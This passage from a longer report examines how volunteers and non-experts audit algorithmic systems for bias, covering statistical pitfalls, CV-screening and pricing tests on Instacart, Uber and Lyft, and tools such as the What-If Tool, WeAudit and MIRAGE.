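Someone who runs 20 tests with a 5% threshold will find at least one apparent effect 64% of the time, even when there are none. One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here means accepting only results that chance would produce less than 0.25% of the time. Another is to repeat the test with fresh runs before accepting a striking result. Stopping early also increases the risk of a false alarm. If a tester checks the count after every 20 runs, up to five times, and stops at the first significant result, the risk rises from 5% to about 14%.

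The simplest protection is to score the same CV more than once before changing it, as in the method of Rauba and colleagues. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports such a test from early 2026 on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Two of the campaign group's staff each submitted their own CV to ten identical job listings (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026). On Talenteria, the same CV for the same legal job scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. When the staff later set a pass mark of 6, two of the ten identical legal candidates fell below it. Manatal was steadier, giving eight of ten identical technologist applications the same score.

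In its reply, Talenteria (2026) accepted that scores may vary and noted that human reviewers can also weigh the same CV differently. It had since moved to a newer model. If someone had put a man's name on the CV that scored 7.23 and a woman's on the one that scored 5.5, the pair would have looked like clear proof of discrimination. The staff found how much the scores varied by applying ten times, which required no statistical training.

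### One pair of names and 35,280 CVs

In June 2026, an informal test of Google's Gemini changed the name on a CV from Jennifer to Jeff. Such a test is easy to understand and share, but a single run covers only one pair of names, one occupation and one of the model's possible responses to each CV.

Even when a model is biased, a single pair can suggest the opposite bias. Gao and colleagues tested thirteen models for gender bias, and only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Yet in 827 of the 2,577 pairs where its answers differed, its answer was yes only for the woman. Ten of the other models favoured women. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only Gemini model tested, showed a gap of 0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero.

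A difference found by swapping the gender in a request for one job may be real even if the average difference across jobs is zero. This is the main lesson of *Automating inequality?*, a study by researchers at Bocconi University in Milan, published in PNAS in November 2026. They had six language models, not including Gemini, write 35,280 CVs for 98 American occupations, with the gender in each request assigned at random. They then had models score the CVs and recommend salaries. The gender gap in screening scores was close to zero across all occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026).

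Within occupations there were gaps in both directions. Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that female candidates scored about 2.7% lower than male ones where women hold under 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. Antipov also reports that in a simulated selection for the most male-dominated occupations, women's chance of getting through was 4.8 percentage points lower. Carlos Carrasco Farré, an AI professor who commented on the study for SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), said that an AI can look fair on average without being fair in any particular profession.

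So two testers, one using an engineer's CV and the other a nurse's, could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both be right. But neither would be likely to detect the effect by hand, because a gap of 2.7% on a score of 6.5 out of 10 is less than 0.2 points, about a tenth of the spread that Privacy International found when it changed nothing.

Salary advice did show an overall gap. When the request stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports that researchers from Harvard and MIT also found that salary advice varied with gender across 86,000 AI responses. But a tester who swaps Jennifer for Jeff may get a different result from one who writes "the candidate is a woman". When the Bocconi researchers signaled gender only through a name, five of the six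 models still recommended less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 recommended more.

The researchers also guarded against reporting only striking results. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass (2024) registered the plan in May 2024, specifying the outcomes to be measured and that only gender would vary. The findings still changed when newer models were tested. In a December 2024 project summary, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that the models of the time discriminated against women. With the newer models in the 2026 paper, the average screening gap had almost disappeared.

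### What LinkedIn's denial leaves open

The critics are right about the LinkedIn experiment, but LinkedIn's denial does not rule out bias. A system can treat women worse without data on anyone's gender if it relies on a proxy, a feature that differs between women and men and so partly stands in for gender. Jain listed position, industry, network and activity among the signals LinkedIn uses. Hinchliffe points out that if men have better positions and networks in business, a feed that rewards those things will favour men.

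Wording can be a proxy for gender too. In the Bocconi study, the models described women more often than men as friendly, helpful and willing to take on extra duties. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a program they had trained could still tell whether a CV was for a man or a woman 81% of the time. Both the wording and the stated gender affected the scores. Work experience can also be a proxy. Walsh, writing for the University of California, describes a study in which ChatGPT generated nearly 40,000 CVs and gave women less work experience than men. A screening program that never sees gender would still give those women lower scores because of their shorter experience.

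On LinkedIn, a feed that learns from what members click on could come to favour a style that readers associate with men. Michelle thought something like this had happened, and that the system, though not "explicitly sexist", treated the way women often write as "a proxy for lower value". Sarah Dean, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Davis that such platforms often draw on a person's whole profile and behaviour, so demographics can affect both what people see and who sees their posts.

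The proxy argument supports the women's suspicion more than their experiment. If the feed responds only to wording, networks and job titles, changing only the gender setting should have no effect. Proxies could explain the gains of Cornish and Michelle, who changed how they wrote, but not Taylor's, which must have come from chance, attention to the trend or some use of gender that LinkedIn denies. Changing the wording while keeping the gender setting fixed would be a better test for a proxy.

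Even that test would be hard to interpret from outside. If a post in a blunter style reaches more people, the software may score that style higher, or it may be showing the post more widely because readers responded to it. An outsider sees only the final audience. LinkedIn could score the same post in two styles, or under two gender settings, before any reader sees it, and repeat this for thousands of posts. Yee and colleagues could test Twitter's cropping software at that scale because they had access to the model.

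LinkedIn has the access to run such a test but has offered little evidence. Jain said only that staff had tested "a number of these posts", so the sample may have been too small to reveal a modest gap, as with Twitter's first test of its cropping software. LinkedIn also told Davis that it uses demographic data to check whether posts from different creators "compete on equal footing". If it published the results of those checks, with sample sizes and margins of error, people could learn far more about the feed than they would from another thousand switched profiles.

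## The view that volunteers should test inside a controlled design

Outsiders can avoid many of the faults in the LinkedIn experiment without any help from the company. An organiser can ask a group of people to make the same request at the same time and to report the result whatever it is. Supporters of this approach want many non-experts to contribute real accounts and local knowledge, while organisers set the timing and inputs and decide how results are recorded.

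Volunteers are hardest to replace when a system may treat each account differently. One researcher can send a language model the same CV a thousand times, but can't easily create hundreds of accounts with years of genuine shopping history. The examples below therefore concern prices and pay. In them, the request stays the same and the whole person making it changes, so they are not counterfactual probes in the strict sense.

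### Identical baskets at the same moment

In 2022 the American grocery delivery company Instacart bought Eversight, a firm whose AI software lets shops experiment with prices. The economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports and the nonprofit news organisation More Perfect Union investigated whether shoppers were seeing different prices for the same goods.

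Consumer Reports emailed members who had joined its earlier volunteer projects on topics such as tap water and broadband bills. It also advertised on social media, and members of More Perfect Union joined. In September 2025 the volunteers took part in hour-long video calls, one for each of four stores. Organisers showed them how to open an Instacart account and select the store. Everyone set up the order for collection, or for delivery to the store's own address, so delivery costs would not affect the comparison.

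The organisers then helped everyone fill a basket from the same list of up to 20 items, specified by brand and packet size. Nobody bought anything. At the end of the call, the volunteers sent in screenshots of the prices and answered questions about themselves. A fifth group did the same in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington, D.C. Its results looked just like the other groups' results, which suggests that the volunteers' locations did not explain the differences.

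The organisers received data from 437 people but used only 193 submissions, 179 from the calls and 14 from the conference room. Some volunteers had left items out of their screenshots. Others had priced an 18-ounce box of Cheerios instead of the 8.9-ounce one, or chosen a Target in Minneapolis instead of Saint Paul. Using the wrong box size or store would have looked like a price difference, so checking the screenshots mattered as much as the timing.

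### What the 193 baskets showed

Shoppers saw more than one price for 74% of the items, or about 71 of 96 comparisons (five tests of 20 items, less four that were unavailable). Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gaps were 23%. At one Washington Safeway, the same box of corn flakes cost $2.99, $3.49 or $3.69. CBS News reported that the prices of some products did not vary at the Seattle store.

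The totals for whole baskets differed less, because few shoppers saw the highest price for everything.

| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

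The organisers put the average gap at about 7%, slightly more than these totals give. They published percentages of shoppers for each store but no head counts. If the 179 online shoppers were divided evenly among the stores, each store's percentages were based on about 45 people. In that case, the 8% in Seattle who saw the cheapest basket were three or four people, and the 5% in Saint Paul who saw the most expensive one were two.

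The percentages are therefore rough, but the price differences are not in doubt. In Saint Paul, nearly every shopper belonged to one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. Volunteers' mistakes would not produce this pattern.

Two friends comparing phones could easily have missed the differences. In Seattle, a box of Wheat Thins crackers had four prices, seen by 8%, 8%, 22% and 62% of shoppers. The chance that two shoppers picked at random saw the same price is

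0.08² + 0.08² + 0.22² + 0.62² ≈ 0.45

Nearly half of all such pairs would have found nothing odd. Larger groups are also more likely to see a rare price. If Instacart shows a price to 8% of customers, the chance that nobody in a group of n people sees it is 0.92ⁿ. That chance is 31% for the 14 people in the conference room and 2% for a group of 45.

### Why the prices differed

The experiment showed that different people saw different prices, but it could not show that their characteristics were the reason, because two volunteers may differ in age, income, phone and shopping habits at once. The organisers still compared average prices by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart. They also used regression, which estimates the effect of one trait while allowing for the others. The differences they found were small and not statistically significant.

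This is weak evidence that traits played no part. The organisers had collected shopping histories only for the two Target stores, and a sample of this size could miss a modest effect. To test a trait directly, they would have to change it, for example by randomly choosing some volunteers to buy only discounted goods for a month before the comparison.

Instacart replied that the volunteers had come across A/B tests, in which a company shows groups of customers different prices to see how sales respond. It said it assigned customers at random, by product category and store location, without using personal or demographic information. The results are consistent with this, since random assignment would leave no link between prices and traits. It could also explain why one shopper with the cheapest basket overall saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

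Gardner and Gedye (2026), two members of the organising groups, point out in their presentation *Same Cart, Different Price* that Instacart's patents mention age, income and purchase history. Patents show what a company has considered doing, which is a good reason to keep testing but not proof that the company did it. They also dispute Instacart's statement that most customers see the standard price, citing the 92% of shoppers who paid more than the lowest price. That figure comes from the Seattle store alone, and both statements can be true, because most shoppers there saw the same price for the crackers, which was also the highest price.

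Instacart had a better case against the claim that its tests could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. The organisers calculated this as 7% of $17,424, Instacart's estimate of such a family's annual spending. A family would pay that much more only if it always saw the most expensive basket and was compared with a family that always saw the cheapest. If the tests were short and random, as Instacart says, the higher and lower prices each family saw would largely cancel out over a year.

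The study appeared on 9 December 2025. Within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer regulator, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Reuters had also reported that the commission was investigating. On 22 December Instacart ended all tests of item prices and promised that families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would see the same prices. Shops can still vary prices between branches, and both shops and brands can still test discounts.

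The company had offered the tests since 2023 and would not say how many customers they had affected, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). To end the tests, the volunteers did not need to prove why prices differed, because many customers objected to paying different prices even if chance alone decided who paid more.

### Seven drivers at one table

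Critics of ride-hailing companies have long suspected that drivers get different pay for the same work, but drivers sit in separate cars and can't easily compare offers. NHPR's *When your boss is an algorithm* (2023) describes two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and filmed what happened. Uber showed them nearly identical jobs but offered one of them slightly more.

More Perfect Union organised a larger version in 2024. Gardner reports in *Here’s What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same* that seven drivers laid their phones on a table in West Hollywood and refreshed their apps as offers came in. In about 45 minutes, Uber offered the same ride to more than one driver 46 times, and the pay differed 29 times, by an average of 12 cents. In about 15 minutes, Lyft's offers differed for 31 of 32 rides, with an average gap of $1.54 between the highest and lowest.

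The gap between Uber's highest and lowest offers averaged 7 cents when two drivers received different offers and 15 cents when more than three did. This increase doesn't mean that Uber treats larger groups less equally, because each extra driver adds another chance of an unusually high or low offer. If offers are drawn at random from the same normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest of five is, on average, about twice the gap between two.

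According to Novara Media's *Taken for a Ride*, Uber says a driver who has further to travel to the passenger may get a higher offer. Putting the phones on one table removes most of that difference, but Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) notes that phones lying side by side can still report different positions. Such an error could plausibly explain the 12 cents. It is a less convincing explanation for Lyft's $1.54, although a 15-minute test with seven drivers is very small.

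Gardner doesn't report whether the same drivers kept getting the lower offers, which would be the best clue to the cause. If the low offers went to drivers at random, small errors in position would be a likely cause. If they kept going to the same two drivers, something about their accounts would be a better explanation.

### Prices that change within seconds

Passengers ran a much larger version of this test. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), 174 volunteers looked up Uber and Lyft fares in March and April 2026, generally checking the same ride within six minutes of one another. Across 30 routes, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups of prices was 42.4%. For one Lyft ride across Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different prices.

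Discounts, which both companies say they personalise, explain part of this. In Atlanta, 37 volunteers recorded the fare for a Lyft ride within the same minute. The fares were about $12.93 or $14.99 before discounts and ranged from $2.28 to $14.99 after them.

Uber objected that the volunteers had not priced the same ride. Instacart says its test prices did not change from minute to minute, so volunteers could compare them during an hour-long call. But Uber's fares can change within seconds, and a screenshot shows the time only to the minute. The app also holds a fare for a while after showing it, so two screenshots from the same minute may show fares set at different moments. Uber added that a burst of requests for one route could look like a rise in demand and push up the price.

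Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who had audited both companies' pricing for San Francisco, told Consumer Reports he doubted that a few dozen people could have such a dramatic effect. Recording each request to the second would help settle this, because if the volunteers were driving up the fare themselves, those who asked later should have paid more.

Uber also criticised the use of the highest and lowest prices, correctly noting that one error can change them. The company later traced prices in the study to individual volunteers and found three user errors. One volunteer had set the app to book rides in advance, which usually costs more. When Consumer Reports removed that person's five prices, the median gap across all 30 routes fell from 49.8% to 42.4%. The organisers had missed this mistake when they checked the screenshots.

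The way Uber found the errors points to a risk for volunteers. On 16 June 2026 the company said it could not match the partial data it had received with its own records. On 25 June it told Consumer Reports that it had used the anonymised data to re-identify the volunteers. People who depend on a platform for their income, such as drivers, may hesitate to join a test if the company can work out who they are.

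### Who chooses the question

Organisers gain control partly by deciding what everyone looks at. In the Instacart experiment, they chose the stores, the groceries and the traits to ask about. When Consumer Reports invited members to one more session that November, it had already decided which remaining hypotheses to examine. The 88 volunteers checked the prices of two products at 15 retailers and found similar differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. They made the finding much broader, but the plan relied more on their accounts and time than on their knowledge.

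A fixed script may prevent the unplanned discoveries that are the main reason for involving users. A volunteer who suspected that prices rose for people who often buy baby formula could not test the idea in an hour spent filling a prescribed basket. Participants in the image-search study by DeVos and colleagues were free to comment on anything they saw, and they noticed gaps that the researchers had missed.

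A controlled design can also leave people out. Volunteers had to follow a video call, use the app, and take and upload screenshots, so the organisers acknowledged that the group had relatively high digital skills. Shoppers who struggle with these tasks might encounter different problems, which this design is unlikely to reveal.

Organisers can reduce these losses by starting with what users already suspect. The two brothers had compared their Uber offers before More Perfect Union brought seven drivers together. The larger test kept their basic idea, but added more drivers and counted every shared offer. An organiser could also leave the last ten minutes of a call for volunteers to try their own comparisons, and treat the results as leads for the next controlled test.

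Keeping a full record also helps. The Instacart volunteers sent screenshots instead of typing in a single number, so the organisers could see more than each item's price. Every shopper at one Washington Safeway saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59, depending on the shopper.

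## How tools for non-expert probing work

In the price comparisons, organisers kept the baskets identical by guiding every volunteer through the same steps. Software can do part of that job for someone testing alone. It can hold most of an input fixed while the tester changes one part, then run both versions and show the results side by side. Researchers have built several such tools since 2018, but tested them on small groups and seldom checked whether the faults people reported were real.

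### Editing one record in the What-If Tool

Google released the What-If Tool in 2018. Wexler's *The What-If Tool* (2018), the launch post, explains that asking "what if" questions about a model often required writing code, which shut out non-programmers. The tool provides a graphical interface instead. The user loads a trained model and a set of records, such as past loan applications, and each record appears as a dot. Selecting a dot shows the record's details, which the user can edit before running the model again.

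In a longer paper with the same title, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this with a neural network that uses American census records to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. One person had $3,411 in capital gains, the profit from selling assets such as shares. The network gave this person a score of 0.34, below the 0.5 needed to predict a high income. When the user raised the capital gains to $20,000, the score rose to 0.99.

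The tool can also find the person in the data who is most similar to the selected one but received the opposite prediction. Wexler and colleagues call this person the nearest counterfactual, although it is a real record rather than an edited copy. To measure similarity, the software adds up the differences between two people across all their features. For a number such as age, it divides the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ages vary in the data. For a category such as gender, it counts a match as 0 and a mismatch as the probability that two random records would match. If the standard deviation of age is 10 years and half the people are women, a man of 30 and a woman of 35 differ by 5/10 for age and 0.5 for gender, for a total of 1.0.

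In the census example, the nearest counterfactual was a slightly younger person who worked longer hours and had no capital gains. This was puzzling, because raising the gains had also produced a prediction of high income. A chart of the score across the whole range of capital gains showed that the network had learned to associate small gains, but not large gains or none, with low income. Someone who had only raised the gains would probably have concluded that higher gains always raise the score.

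A group of MIT students used the search on a model they had trained to imitate Boston police officers' decisions about whom to frisk. They expected age, gender and race to matter, and all three did. But for many stops, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the date, the time and the officer. The students could reverse many predictions by changing the officer alone, and they concluded that the officer was the most important feature.

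The distance formula makes this kind of match easy to find. If 500 officers had each made the same number of stops, two random records would share an officer one time in 500, so a different officer would add only 0.002 to the distance. A different gender would add 0.5 if half the people stopped were women. The officer did affect the predictions, but the search will tend to return a change of officer before a change of gender or race, even if any of these changes would reverse the decision.

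The tool also exposed faults that professionals had missed. A researcher at a large technology company noticed that changing one feature never affected the score, and traced this to a bug that had kept the feature from reaching the model. This resembles the case of the CV model, whose output does not change when a forklift licence is missing.

Wexler and colleagues had hoped that journalists, activists and civil society groups would use the tool too. But it requires a trained model and a dataset, and most people who had both also had some experience with machine learning. The warehouse company could load its CV model and past applications. Amina has neither, so she couldn't use the tool even if its interface were simpler.

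Even people with the right files can misread the displays. In *FairSight* (2019), Ahn and Lin compared Google's What-If Tool with a rival they had built. After a 25-minute tutorial, their 20 participants, mostly graduate students who knew machine learning, identified the relevant information 80% of the time with the What-If Tool and 95% of the time with FairSight. Ahn and Lin were not neutral judges, but if trained users made errors a fifth of the time with Google's tool, untrained users may do worse. When Nakao and colleagues showed bank staff a plot of similar loan applications, loan officers and data scientists liked the idea but did not understand how the software had calculated similarity. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) found that most fairness tools were still for data scientists and machine-learning experts.

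### Flipping the gender of every loan applicant

*Revealing Neural Network Bias to Non-Experts Through Interactive Counterfactual Examples* (Myers, Freed and colleagues, 2020) presents a prototype called CEB (Counterfactual Examples for Bias). It comes with its own model and a dataset of 480 loan applications, far more from men than from women. The model, a neural network, gives each application a score from 0 to 100% and accepts those that score at least 50%.

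The first of four screens shows all the applicants, and the second splits them into four groups. CEB forms these groups from the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce while processing an application. It uses a method called t-SNE to reduce each applicant's activations to a point on a flat map, then groups nearby points. Applications with similar activations tend to get similar scores, even if the applicants' details differ. If women with high incomes end up in the same group as men with low incomes, the user has reason to suspect that women need higher incomes than men to get the same score.

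On the third screen, CEB switches the recorded gender of every applicant in a group and runs the network again. It shows the old and new groups side by side, placing groups with higher average scores higher up. The fourth screen animates the change, with dots moving from their old groups to their new ones. The user can hover over an arrow between two groups to see how many applicants made that move, their genders and their average score. For example, a user might see several men drop to a lower group after CEB relabels them as women.

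Myers and colleagues gave the prototype to six experts for up to 20 minutes each. Two were AI researchers, three specialised in how people use software, and one was a sociologist. Myers and colleagues told the experts that their version might be biased or unbiased, so that they would judge for themselves. The only version was biased, and all six experts said it was.

Someone who calls every model biased would also have scored six out of six. To measure how often users see bias that isn't there, Myers and colleagues would need to give some users a fair network. They plan to include unbiased data in future versions.

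The test also included no ordinary members of the public, and Myers and colleagues left testing with non-experts for later. They count four of the six participants as intended users because they did not specialise in AI, but all four were professional researchers. The experts without an AI background took longer to work out how CEB had formed the groups, partly because the screen described each group by features such as income. Three who spent longer on the early screens were unsure what had changed until they saw the animation. One never found the scores behind the arrows, which other experts treated as important evidence.

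Four experts asked to change features other than gender. The designers had decided which suspicion users could test, so a user who suspected that the network penalised self-employed people could not check.

### Changes that leave the decision alone

A tester can also look for changes that don't affect the model's decision. In *NOMATTERXAI*, Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2024) built software that searches for "alterfactual" examples, which differ from the original input as much as possible without changing the decision. For the warehouse model, such an example might show that this applicant would get an interview whether her name was Claire or Amina.

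The software works on classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as toxic and harmless. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much the model's confidence falls. Then, starting with the words that matter least, it replaces each with an opposite or another word of the same kind, so "jazz" might become "rock" and "Republicans" might become "Democrats". The replacements come from ConceptNet, a database of relationships between words, or from ChatGPT. The software keeps a replacement only if the text stays in the same category, the model's confidence moves by no more than five percentage points, and the new sentence remains close in meaning to the old one. In tests on four datasets, it found an altered version that met these conditions for roughly 70% to 95% of texts.

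A single example is weak evidence that a model is fair, because the software discards every replacement that changes the decision. Even if the warehouse model rejected most applicants called Amina because of their name, the search could still find a CV on which the name made no difference. The search's success rate when it may change only words such as "he" and "she" is more informative, because it should be low if the model relies heavily on gender. Nguyen and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.7 or stronger) between this success rate and a standard measure of gender bias.

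Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the success rate could help people choose between models. They swapped the gender words in 500 online comments and wrote one sentence for each model, giving the percentage of the time that its decisions stayed the same. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, read the sentences for two models and chose the less biased one. The three models tested had bias scores of 17.1%, 5.5% and 0.7%. The researchers recruited 149 workers and discarded the answers of 29 who had rushed or failed an attention check. The remaining workers did better than chance on all three pairs of models.

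The workers needed no knowledge of AI, but the researchers required them to have a bachelor's degree and a long record of accepted work. The workers only had to compare two percentages and understand that the higher one meant less bias. They did not choose changes, run tests or look through altered comments.

Even so, the evidence that workers could rank the models was strongest for the two with the closest bias scores (5.5% and 0.7%) and weakest for the two furthest apart (17.1% and 0.7%). If the workers had understood the percentages, the widest gap should have been at least as easy to spot as the narrowest. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that a summary can help people rank models, and none about whether they can test a model themselves.

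### Comparing two prompts in WeAudit

WeAudit lets users choose their own tests. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built it for image generators, which produce pictures from a written request, or prompt. They divide an audit into six activities: explore, inspect, reflect, report, discuss and verify.

The user starts by looking for prompts that might produce harmful pictures. Users who need ideas can open worked examples, such as "a politician giving a speech" paired with "a politician's secretary giving a speech", with a note on who might be harmed. Deng and colleagues had first tried a list of harm categories, but browsing it distracted people from testing. The user then enters two prompts and compares the two sets of pictures side by side. A sidebar keeps earlier attempts, and several people in the later study noticed a problem only when they looked back through them.

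After reflecting on whom the pictures might harm, the user fills in a report. Deng and colleagues based the form partly on interviews with seven people who work on AI products, who wanted to know what users had seen, why it was harmful and to whom. The form asks for these details and for how the pictures would look if the problem were fixed. Users also needed guidance, because in an early trial with 11 people aged 18 to 80, all of them struggled to explain what was wrong with a picture. One compared "rich people" with "poor people" and saw that the poor people were all dressed in the same style, but could not say why this was a problem. The finished report goes to a forum, where others can discuss it, and additional people verify it by answering questions about it.

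In the main study, 45 students at an American university spent 40 minutes testing Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, and could continue on the forum for three weeks. They produced 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts. One student thought the pictures for "Pakistani people" were fine until seeing them beside those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

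Examples like this show that a side-by-side view can reveal a difference that isn't visible in a single set of pictures. But every student had the comparison page, so nobody knows how many faults they would have found by entering one prompt at a time.

Students who opened more of the worked examples filed more reports per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but those who read many examples often submitted close variations on them. One student viewed an example comparing professional and unprofessional hairstyles, then reported on professional and unprofessional headshots. WeAudit also displayed topics that other users had neglected, and 12 students said this encouraged them to explore those topics. Even so, race and gender accounted for 69% of the labels that students gave to the affected groups.

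Some students contributed more through discussion than through testing. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters had filed only one or two reports. Comments sometimes challenged a finding. For example, when one student reported a difference between an "angry person" and "angry women", another replied that the men and women had very similar expressions.

In the study, 84 crowdworkers carried out the last activity, verify, by reading the reports and judging, among other things, whether they could understand why the reporter found the pictures harmful. On average, 80% could. They did not have to enter the prompts again, so a false alarm with a clear explanation could pass. A good report could also fail. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most crowdworkers did not, possibly because few crowdworkers belonged to the same group as the reporter.

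Repeating the test matters because an image generator normally produces different pictures each time. One student's comment mentions six pictures for a prompt. Suppose the generator draws a woman half the time for both "a doctor" and "a good doctor". With six pictures of each, the numbers of women will differ by three or more in 14.6% of comparisons, even though the prompts have the same effect. The students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they filed. If someone tries five pairs that have no real difference, the chance that at least one pair shows a gap this large is

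1 − 0.854⁵ ≈ 0.55

A student who reports only the most striking pair makes the same mistake as the LinkedIn users who published only their gains. Entering that pair again and counting only the new pictures would remove most of the resulting false alarms.

Deng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who evaluate generative AI for technology companies. All ten found the students' reports helpful for understanding the harms, and all could imagine using side-by-side comparison when they asked users to test a product. They particularly valued the answers about who was harmed and why. Several said other users' surprise would help them decide what to fix first. Surprise is a reasonable guide to how the public will react, but a chance result can also surprise users.

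The interviewees were less positive about the format. Some wanted a severity rating and expected open-ended answers to be hard to analyse in large numbers. Crowdworkers and the research team had already found dozens of reports difficult to interpret. Deng and colleagues think this may be because the form had no question about what the pictures were for. People can more easily say what a picture of a professor should look like if they know it is meant for a university's recruitment leaflet.

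### Four image models on one screen

MIRAGE, built by a team that included several of WeAudit's designers, keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. The user picks up to four image generators from a list of thirty and enters one prompt. While the pictures load, MIRAGE asks why the user chose the prompt and what they expect to see. It then shows eight pictures from each model.

In *Seeing Twice*, Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 15 volunteers test image-generating models. The volunteers were aged 18 to 76, and their experience with AI ranged from minimal to advanced. In a 45-minute session, each used the prompt "a fancy dinner party" and two of their own. For each prompt, they first saw eight pictures from one model, which was always the same model, and then all 32 pictures from four models.

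The extra pictures changed what some people looked for. One participant asked for "an intern working in the city of Pittsburgh" and noticed only that the first model put everyone outdoors. With pictures from all four models on the screen, the participant saw that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes while lighter-skinned workers wore office clothes. People looking at the dinner parties noticed that every table was long and rectangular, a more Western style than the round tables common in Asia.

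According to the study's summary, most participants moved from examining single pictures to looking for general patterns. The detailed findings list four people who reported this shift and two others who noticed things they had missed in the first set. Several participants also began to describe the models by style, calling one "cartoonish" and another "colorful and vibrant".

The number of pictures could explain much of this. Suppose 10% of each model's pictures for a prompt contain a certain stereotype. The chance of seeing it at least once is then 57% in eight pictures and 97% in 32. Participants also saw the larger set second, after thinking about the prompt and rating the first pictures. A fairer test would show some people 32 pictures from one model and others eight from each of four models. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues propose controlled experiments as their next step.

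If all four generators dress darker-skinned interns for construction work, the problem is wider than one company's product, but comparing them doesn't show which words in the prompt lead to those pictures. To find out, the user would have to change "intern" to "manager", or take out "Pittsburgh", and run the same models again. Some bilingual participants compared prompts in different languages and found that English prompts produced more accurate pictures than Portuguese or Chinese ones.

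### What the tools control and what they leave open

The five tools differ most in how much freedom they give the user. They also differ in how easily someone else could repeat a test.

| Tool | Who chooses the change | Outputs shown | Whether chance is visible | Whether someone else can repeat the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool | The user, for any feature | One edited record, or results for whole groups | Group sizes, but no margins of error | Yes, with the same model and data |
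| CEB | The designers, who chose gender | Average scores for groups of applicants | No | Yes, in the same prototype |
| NoMatterXAI | The software | One altered text, or a percentage for many | No | Mostly, though ChatGPT may suggest different words |
| WeAudit | The user, for any wording | A set of pictures for each of two prompts | Only as variety within each set | Yes, but with new pictures |
| MIRAGE | The user, who picks the prompt and the models | Eight pictures from each of up to four models | Only as variety within each set | Yes, but with new pictures |

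People who can choose any change can test suspicions that the designers never had, as the student who compared Indian and Pakistani people did. They can also try many changes and stop when one gives a striking result. CEB prevents this by allowing only one test, but then users can't apply their knowledge. Later tools encourage more searching. With *Vipera* (2025), which adds AI support, users tried more prompts and more criteria for judging the pictures. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues designed AI agents to help at every stage of an audit. More searching should uncover more real faults, but it will also produce more chance differences, so a tool that speeds up the search also needs to repeat the tests that gave promising results.

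Chance affects the tools in different ways. A network like CEB's normally gives the same application the same score every time, so rerunning it would add nothing. The uncertainty comes from using a few hundred records to draw a conclusion about applicants in general. With an image generator, six or eight pictures give a rough idea of how much the output varies, but the user can't tell from them how large a difference between two sets would have to be before chance was an unlikely explanation.

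None of the five tools compares the change under test with a harmless change. Yang and colleagues found that studies using changed prompts have typically lacked such a baseline too. A tool for the warehouse model could provide one without requiring users to know statistics. It would send Claire's CV in two batches of 50, send Amina's in a third, and display all three results. If the model accepts Claire's CV 60% of the time, her two batches will typically differ by about eight percentage points. A user who sees that gap between identical CVs will not give much weight to a five-point gap between Claire and Amina. A fourth batch, with one sentence of Claire's CV reworded, would show how much of any larger gap might be due to brittleness.

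To repeat someone else's test, a person needs the exact inputs, model version and settings. WeAudit saves the prompts and pictures, and the students used a numbered version of a public model, so another tester could run the same comparison and check whether the same pattern appeared. The new pictures would probably differ from the originals because an image generator starts from random noise. If the report also recorded the seed, the number that fixes this noise, the tester could often recreate the original pictures, but this would only confirm that the report was honest. To find out whether the model usually treats the two prompts differently, the tester would need to generate more pictures with new seeds.

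## Do community testers find faults that experts missed?

To settle this question, researchers would need both groups to test the same system. They might give 20 warehouse workers and 20 professional auditors the same CV model for three hours, then pool the reported faults and remove any sign of who found them. Other people would repeat each test and judge whether the fault was real. The researchers could then count each group's false alarms and the confirmed faults that only that group had found.

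A fair comparison gives both groups equal time, because whoever runs more tests will usually find more. It also has their reports checked blind, because a judge who expects affected people to be perceptive may accept weak reports from them. Most of the studies below had no expert group. They compare community testers with earlier expert findings or with a standard score, so a fault that looks new may be one that no expert had looked for. Only one of them, a workshop with teenagers, changed inputs systematically.

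### Predicting one person's view of thousands of comments

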